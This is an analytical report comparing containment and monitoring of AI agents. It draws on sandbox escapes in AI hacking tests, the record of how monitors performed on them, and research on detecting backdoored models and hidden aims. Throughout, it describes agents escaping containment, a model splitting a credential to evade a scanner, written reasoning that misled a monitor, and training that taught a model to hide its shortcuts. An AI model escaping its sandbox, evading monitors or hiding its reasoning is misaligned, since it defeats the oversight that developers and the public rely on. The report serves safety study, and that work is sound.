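2. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

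People could not have done the second stage, because at 15 minutes a transcript it would have taken about 1,150 years of full-time work. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of the transcripts it read, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

Finding the four incidents again is a weak test of the scan, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A scan that caught four out of four could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The scan's first stage would also miss a model that did damage inside the company without contacting the internet.

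### Testing monitors on past incidents

Both companies then checked whether their monitors would have caught these incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors in response to the incidents, so this behaviour was easier to catch than something new would be.

Older monitors did less well. The filters that stop people from using Claude for hacking would have blocked the first three incidents, but they would also have blocked the tests, because they reacted to the opening instructions, before the model had done anything. These alerts are what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers, since the filters correctly detected hacking that Anthropic had asked for. When Anthropic scored the model's actions alone, the filters still flagged more than 40% of its turns,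 but this doesn't show that they could distinguish an attack on a practice machine from an attack on a real company.

Another monitor, which checks coding agents' actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the PyPI incident and 55% in the attack on the company with the same name, but only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic counts this as blocking two of the three incidents.

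A third monitor reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage. It would probably have missed the PyPI incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor about the situation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with that reasoning included and about 50% without it. It would have flagged the research model's intrusion, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had done harm.

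OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, but the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, didn't prevent it. An earlier or clearer alarm helps only if staff respond to it differently.

Anthropic has also found that people sometimes overrule monitors that are right. Its automated monitors flag training tasks that are broken or that a model can cheat on, and human reviewers decide what to do about each flag. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A review in the spring flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, so faults were too common for the base-rate problem to explain these mistakes. The volume of tasks may explain them, because the company was producing tasks faster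 than people could check them. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What the laboratories then bought

Both companies strengthened restriction and detection at the same time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for risky code, with two independent layers of network control | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests, and a check before each test that the sandbox is sealed |
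| Standing access | Fewer permanent privileges and shared services | Fewer people and programs with permanent access to models and customer data |
| Live monitoring | Detectors on a model's internal activity, with more expensive checks behind them | A classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Time limit | A target of 30 minutes to raise an alert, then 30 minutes to show that a top-priority one is false | None needed for the block, which is immediate |

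Anthropic had started reducing standing access in April, before it knew about any of the incidents. It had also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In that work, it largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

The time limit may be OpenAI's most useful change, because staff must now pause a test unless they can clear the alert in time. In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. On 19 July the new rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, if the alarm had counted as top-priority and staff had known which test to pause. Staff identified the test only later, and OpenAI is now building tools to identify and stop tests quickly.

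But the rule might not have changed the decision in June. The responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, and could have cleared the alert as a false positive for that reason.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the 20% monitoring overhead as an estimate and says that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure leaves out the staff who answer alerts and the research that waits while they do. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays", but neither company has published a comparable figure for isolation, so it is impossible to say which defence was cheaper.

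Some of the simplest changes make models less likely to attempt an intrusion, rather than restricting or detecting it. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product can cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the tests. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, and to tell the model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. These changes lower N, the number of attempts in the marginal-value formula, and so reduce the value of both restriction and detection.

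### Whether better containment would have been enough

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. The experts are almost certainly right about Anthropic's four. The company believes none of them would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Somebody could have checked the isolation before the first test by trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox, which would have taken far less effort than monitoring every run.

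The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Its sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Least privilege does recommend that sandboxes not share a service or its credentials, though that is easy to say afterwards. Even after OpenAI repaired the service in early July, agents got out again within days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, after the company had announced much stronger isolation. According to the article's headline, the kill switch also failed.

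OpenAI then moved its frontier training offline and set its own strongest models to attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that escaped hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. These results suggest that p, the chance of getting past restriction, is still well above zero for the most capable models. OpenAI has kept monitoring as a backup. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and the system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

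The other reading, that only monitoring revealed that containment had failed, is also largely right. Anthropic's open connection caused no errors and interrupted nobody's work, so the company had no reason to fix it until it read the transcripts. Hugging Face's discovery and OpenAI's alarm together led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led to Anthropic's search. The Hugging Face incident also prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion. As with Storm-0558 and SolarWinds, much of the benefit of one discovery went to other organisations.

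But most of this monitoring consisted of searching stored records long after the runs had ended. These searches allowed repairs and warnings but prevented none of the original loss. Anthropic's cases are good evidence for keeping complete records and searching all of them, but weaker evidence for paying for live alarms. The Hugging Face case is better evidence for live alarms, since one went off in time and a different decision would probably have prevented the breach. The UK institute's test needed internet access, so it could not be fully contained and had to rely more on monitoring.

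The table also includes only incidents that somebody found and chose to disclose. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has revealed similar cases, but a developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report. The rate of 1 in 23,500 comes from hacking tests in which safeguards were off and internet access was possible, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic searched for contact with the internet and found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four incidents. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders, but they described these attempts in their written reasoning. A model that caused harm without leaving a readable record would be much less likely to appear in the table.

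## Which lessons carry over to detecting compromised models

Most evidence about detection concerns people who break into other people's computers, whereas a compromised model is already inside the system. A developer can end up with a compromised model in several different ways, and a detector that works for one kind of compromise may be useless for another.

### Three kinds of compromised model

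An attacker might tamper with a model during training by slipping poisoned examples into the data, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, makes it write insecure code. This is called a backdoor, or trojan, and it makes the model like a human sleeper agent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Detectors look for the trigger, for traces of the poisoned examples, or for oddities in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

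An attacker can also hijack a trustworthy model through prompt injection, by putting commands in the text it reads. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges in a pilot report on sabotage risk that its model Claude Opus 4 is susceptible to this. Inspecting the weights won't reveal the attack, because it doesn't change them. A detector has to look for commands hidden in emails and web pages, or for actions that don't follow from the user's request.

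Finally, training can unintentionally give a model unwanted aims. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. In such cases, there may be no trigger or attacker. Auditors look for patterns across many situations in the model's actions, written reasoning and internal activity. The closest human case is a disloyal insider, such as the North Korean IT workers.

### What carries over from human intruders

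Hardening came first in the insurance data, and that lesson carries over well to hijacked models. An agent that reads less text from strangers and has fewer permissions gives an attacker fewer ways in and less to take. For tampering, the equivalent is checking where data and models come from. This prevents some tampering, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, think no single organisation can fully vet all the outside data and models it uses. A model with unwanted aims doesn't need to break in, because its developer gave it access. Removing access still limits the damage, but a programming agent that can't run commands isn't very useful.

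So the advice to start by removing needless access applies to all three kinds of model. The ranking doesn't carry over, because it came from comparing insurance claims between firms, and nobody has similar data for AI agents.

Speed is a further reason to restrict models, because a rule that blocks an action works just as well when they act quickly. The research company Trajectory Labs ran a test in which about 40 agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon sent 36,411 requests in three hours, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). At that rate, more than three a second, the agents would have sent about 2,000 more requests while someone took ten minutes to read an alert.

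The evidence that detection helps more where exposure is low was already weak, since Matsukawa's 14-point difference could have been chance. One explanation was that restriction slows intruders down, but this carries over poorly because a model may need only minutes to get past an obstacle that would take a person a day. A better reason to expect the same pattern is that unusual actions stand out when a model, like any other program, has a narrow job. Detection is therefore likely to be most accurate in tightly restricted deployments, where there is the least left for it to do.

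Insiders stayed hidden longest among human intruders, and models with backdoors or unwanted aims could also stay hidden for a long time. A backdoor might stay dormant for years. The number of harmful actions a model takes before discovery is a better measure of harm than how long it stays hidden, because a dormant model does no damage and an active one could do a great deal in an hour.

Developers can log every action, but they need to read the log as a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a credential to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running. A monitor that judges one action at a time could easily have passed each step. Logs also help less if a model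 needs to act only once. Anthropic thought its monitoring would probably notice if Opus 4 attempted many suspicious actions, but its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions.

The lesson that even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare carries over fully. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector that looks for triggers in prompts. On clean models, it flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts, close to its 5% target. At that rate, a service handling a million prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms daily.

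A true alarm can be much more useful, though, because copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose a fault makes a model misbehave in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a monitor catches half of these but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it raises about 1,005 alarms, of which five are real. Checking them all at 15 minutes each takes about 250 hours. If ten disloyal employees had each caused one of the ten bad conversations, this work would expose five of them, but if copies of one model had caused them, a single confirmed case would expose the fault in every copy.

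Developers can also pause a model and rerun a suspicious task, a follow-up test that polygraph examiners lacked. After OpenAI staff saw a model get around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and replayed some of the old tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. However, a clean replay doesn't clear a model, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could only partly recreate the original conditions.

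Deterrence carries over worst. A backdoor responds to its trigger, and a hijacked model follows its injected instructions, whatever the chance of getting caught. A model with aims of its own might hold back if it expected its developer to discover and retrain it, but it might equally wait until nobody was watching. In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 4 showed clear signs of knowing it was being tested in about 5% of conversations, without significant changes in behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about whether the model hides bad behaviour during tests, but it isn't evidence that detection deters it. The deterrence threshold depends on a penalty that the attacker cares about, and nobody has shown that models have one, so a detection budget should assign no value to deterrence.

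### Finding planted backdoors

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its teams built two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find inputs that set off a backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

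A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors scored 1 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5. This matters because an attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of users may accept a backdoor that often fails. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the typical score fell by less than 0.05.

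A developer can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In TrojAI, the median score for probes was 0.993. Scores depended mostly on how the attacker had trained the model. Probes averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. These probes were trained on examples of each backdoor in action, which a real defender wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, but warns that they may fail on other model families or on backdoors trained to evade them.

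*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without assumptions about the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to leak some of these examples, then looks for phrases in them that produce unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another). AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

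Other researchers have tried different signals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's weights with those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it until a trigger appears, which requires no access to the weights.

| Study | Backdoors found | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
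|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | 21% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All, in a run with 50 suspect models | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction | 39% |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | 23 triggers in 1,067 tries | 2 in 1,185 tries on clean models | 0.5% per try |

The detection rates are impressive, but the false-alarm rates are barely known. The weight comparison at first flagged two of the six clean models because their makers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A correction removed both errors. Someone screening models from strangers would encounter many such training differences and would not have a correction ready for each.

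If each try is independent, screening a model with 100 tries of the feedback method would find a trigger in about 89% of backdoored models and report a false one in about 16% of clean models. If 1 in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 1 in 18 flagged models would have one. That is tolerable because staff can check a suspected trigger by feeding it to the model many times.

Detecting a backdoor is also easier than identifying its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) separated all eight backdoored models it tested from benign ones, including one in which the trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. But *ToxScreen* (2026) ranked the planted trigger first in only 14 of 28 cases, and in the top three in 17. Inputs similar to the trigger sometimes activate a backdoor too, which helps defenders. In one *ToxScreen* model, the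 planted trigger was "Joe Biden", but the names of other presidents also activated the backdoor.

### Finding hidden aims

Unwanted aims are harder to test for because nobody has a collection of models known to have acquired them naturally. Researchers plant them instead. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

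The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

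These figures overstate the auditor's accuracy, because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Using chat alone, the auditor found one model's planted hostility to AI regulation in one run out of 16. A developer in that position would have 160 guesses to check, and only one run would contain the right one. All the models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a clean model. One tool pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, but this often produced false confessions, and the auditor's success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

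A more capable auditor would probably do better. Human teams have had mixed results, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Three of four teams found a hidden aim that Anthropic's researchers had planted in a model. But in another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, since the training that plants them changes only a small, fairly readable part of the model.

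Anthropic audited Opus 4 using well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction, and found little evidence of coherent hidden goals. The audit's methods had earlier caught planted misbehaviour in two exercises. That is some reason to trust them, though two successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. Anthropic made no significant use of tools that examine a model's internals, and it expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of these tests.

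### Why training against a detector can spoil it

Penalising detected bad behaviour in training may teach a model to hide that behaviour, because the penalty applies only to what the detector can pick up. A model that cheats and writes about it in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and either change makes alarms rarer. Training reinforces whichever change raises the score, and leaving out a sentence may be easier than solving the task honestly.

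In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning in one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

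A monitor that relies on written reasoning could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number missing from the written reasoning roughly quadrupled. Staff who tracked only the count of suspicious words would have seen it fall and thought training was going well.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. But the penalty is a likely cause, because in a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4, whose training put some pressure on its written reasoning. Internal miscommunication about this was discovered only when METR asked questions, and Anthropic then moved away from the practice in newer models.

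The same thing could happen with probes or with an auditor's tests. Even without a direct penalty, a developer who keeps retraining until an alarm stops may select a model whose faults the detector misses. It is safer to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. A developer who finds a fault can still repair it, but should fix the cause, such as a coding test that rewards cheating, and then check for the fault with a method that wasn't used in the repair.

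### Where the money should go

The best argument for investing in detection is that a developer can't anticipate every fault, and discovering one is far more useful with models than with people. OpenAI's staff found failures in monitored use that its earlier tests had missed, and the repairs protected every later use of the model. Developers can also often read a model's reasoning, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that doing so can work far better than watching actions alone. The most valuable agents need broad access, so a developer who relies on containment has to give up much of their usefulness.

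Those who would spend the money on containment can answer that a sandbox limits a backdoored, hijacked or disloyal model equally, before it does harm and without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Most evidence that detectors work comes from faults that researchers planted, and detectors may get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its highest level of loss-of-control risk partly as one where monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. If a model reaches that level, a lack of alerts is no longer evidence of safety. Finding a backdoor may not lead to a repair either. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so the developer may have to withdraw the model.

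The argument for containment is convincing for any task a model can do in a sandbox, but much weaker for agents that have to work on live systems, where the choice depends on numbers.

### Two invented deployments

The marginal-value formula from the first section can help with that choice. The table applies it to two models, one that summarises documents in a sealed sandbox and another that maintains a company's software with broad access. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show how the decision works.

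| | Boxed summariser | Agent with broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts a year (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Share that get past restriction (p) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of those caught in time (d) | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the loss avoided when caught (r) | 80% | 50% |
| Loss from an uninterrupted act (L) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly cost of monitoring (C) | $0.5 million | $8 million |
| **Yearly saving, without repair** | $0.16 million | $6 million |
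| **Marginal value, without repair** | −$0.34 million | −$2 million |
| **Marginal value, with a 50% chance of repair** | −$0.33 million | $12 million |

Without repair, monitoring loses money in both cases. The last row adds the value of one discovery, on the assumption that all the attempts come from a single fault that every copy shares, that they are spread over the year, and that the first catch has a 50% chance of leading to a complete repair. About 20 acts by the broad-access agent would get past restriction in a year and cost $40 million. If the repair works, only about 3.3 of them happen, including the one that staff catch, which saves about $34 million. If it fails, monitoring still saves $6 million. The average saving is about $20 million, well above the cost of monitoring.

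Whether monitoring pays off for this agent depends on the chance that the repair works, and the break-even chance is just 7%. But if the attempts are injected commands from many unrelated attackers, stopping one trick may not stop the others, in which case monitoring again loses $2 million a year. It also loses that much if a shared trigger sets off all 20 acts within an hour, because the repair comes too late.

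Repair hardly matters for the boxed model, because so few of its acts escape that there is seldom a second one to prevent. The input that changes the decision is p, the share of attempts that escape. Monitoring becomes worthwhile if p is 0.31% instead of 0.1%. A developer could check this by staging escape attempts. About 960 in a row without a success would make a rate of 0.31% or more unlikely, but only for methods the testers thought of.

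Containment can save about as much as monitoring with a 50% chance of repair, even for the agent with broad access. If the company spent the $8 million on tighter permissions and halved p, it would prevent ten acts and save $20 million. The better choice would then depend on how much useful work the tighter permissions blocked.

All these figures also assume that the model has a fault. If the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance of a fault, the expected saving from monitoring the broad-access agent falls from $20 million to $2 million, and live monitoring loses $6 million a year. It would pay for itself only if the chance of a fault were at least 40%, or if each act cost about $8 million. Searching stored records could be better value. If staff found each act a week late, they could not reduce its damage, but they could still repair the fault before most of the later acts. With a 10%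 chance of a fault and a 50% chance of repair, this would save about $1.6 million a year, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that.
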